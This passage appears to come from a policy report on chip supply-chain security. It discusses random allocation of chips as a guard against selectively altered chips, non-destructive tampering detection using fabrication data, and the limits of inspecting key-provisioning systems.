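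Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of chips. Suppose a factory has altered 10 chips out of 100,000 for a customer who is buying 1,000. If the factory chooses which chips to send, the customer can get all 10. With random selection, the customer would get 0.1 of them on average, and would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting none. This protects against a few altered chips, which destructive sampling would almost certainly miss. It wouldn't stop the customer from buying through several front companies, or protect other customers if every chip were altered.

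IBM's Effendi Leobandung described to NIST a method that uses data collected during fabrication to detect tampering without destroying chips. But neither this method nor a camera is likely to reveal that someone has copied a file of injected keys. Inspectors looking for such copying would need access to the provisioning computers and their logs, which companies and governments may be far less willing to allow than a tour of the production line.
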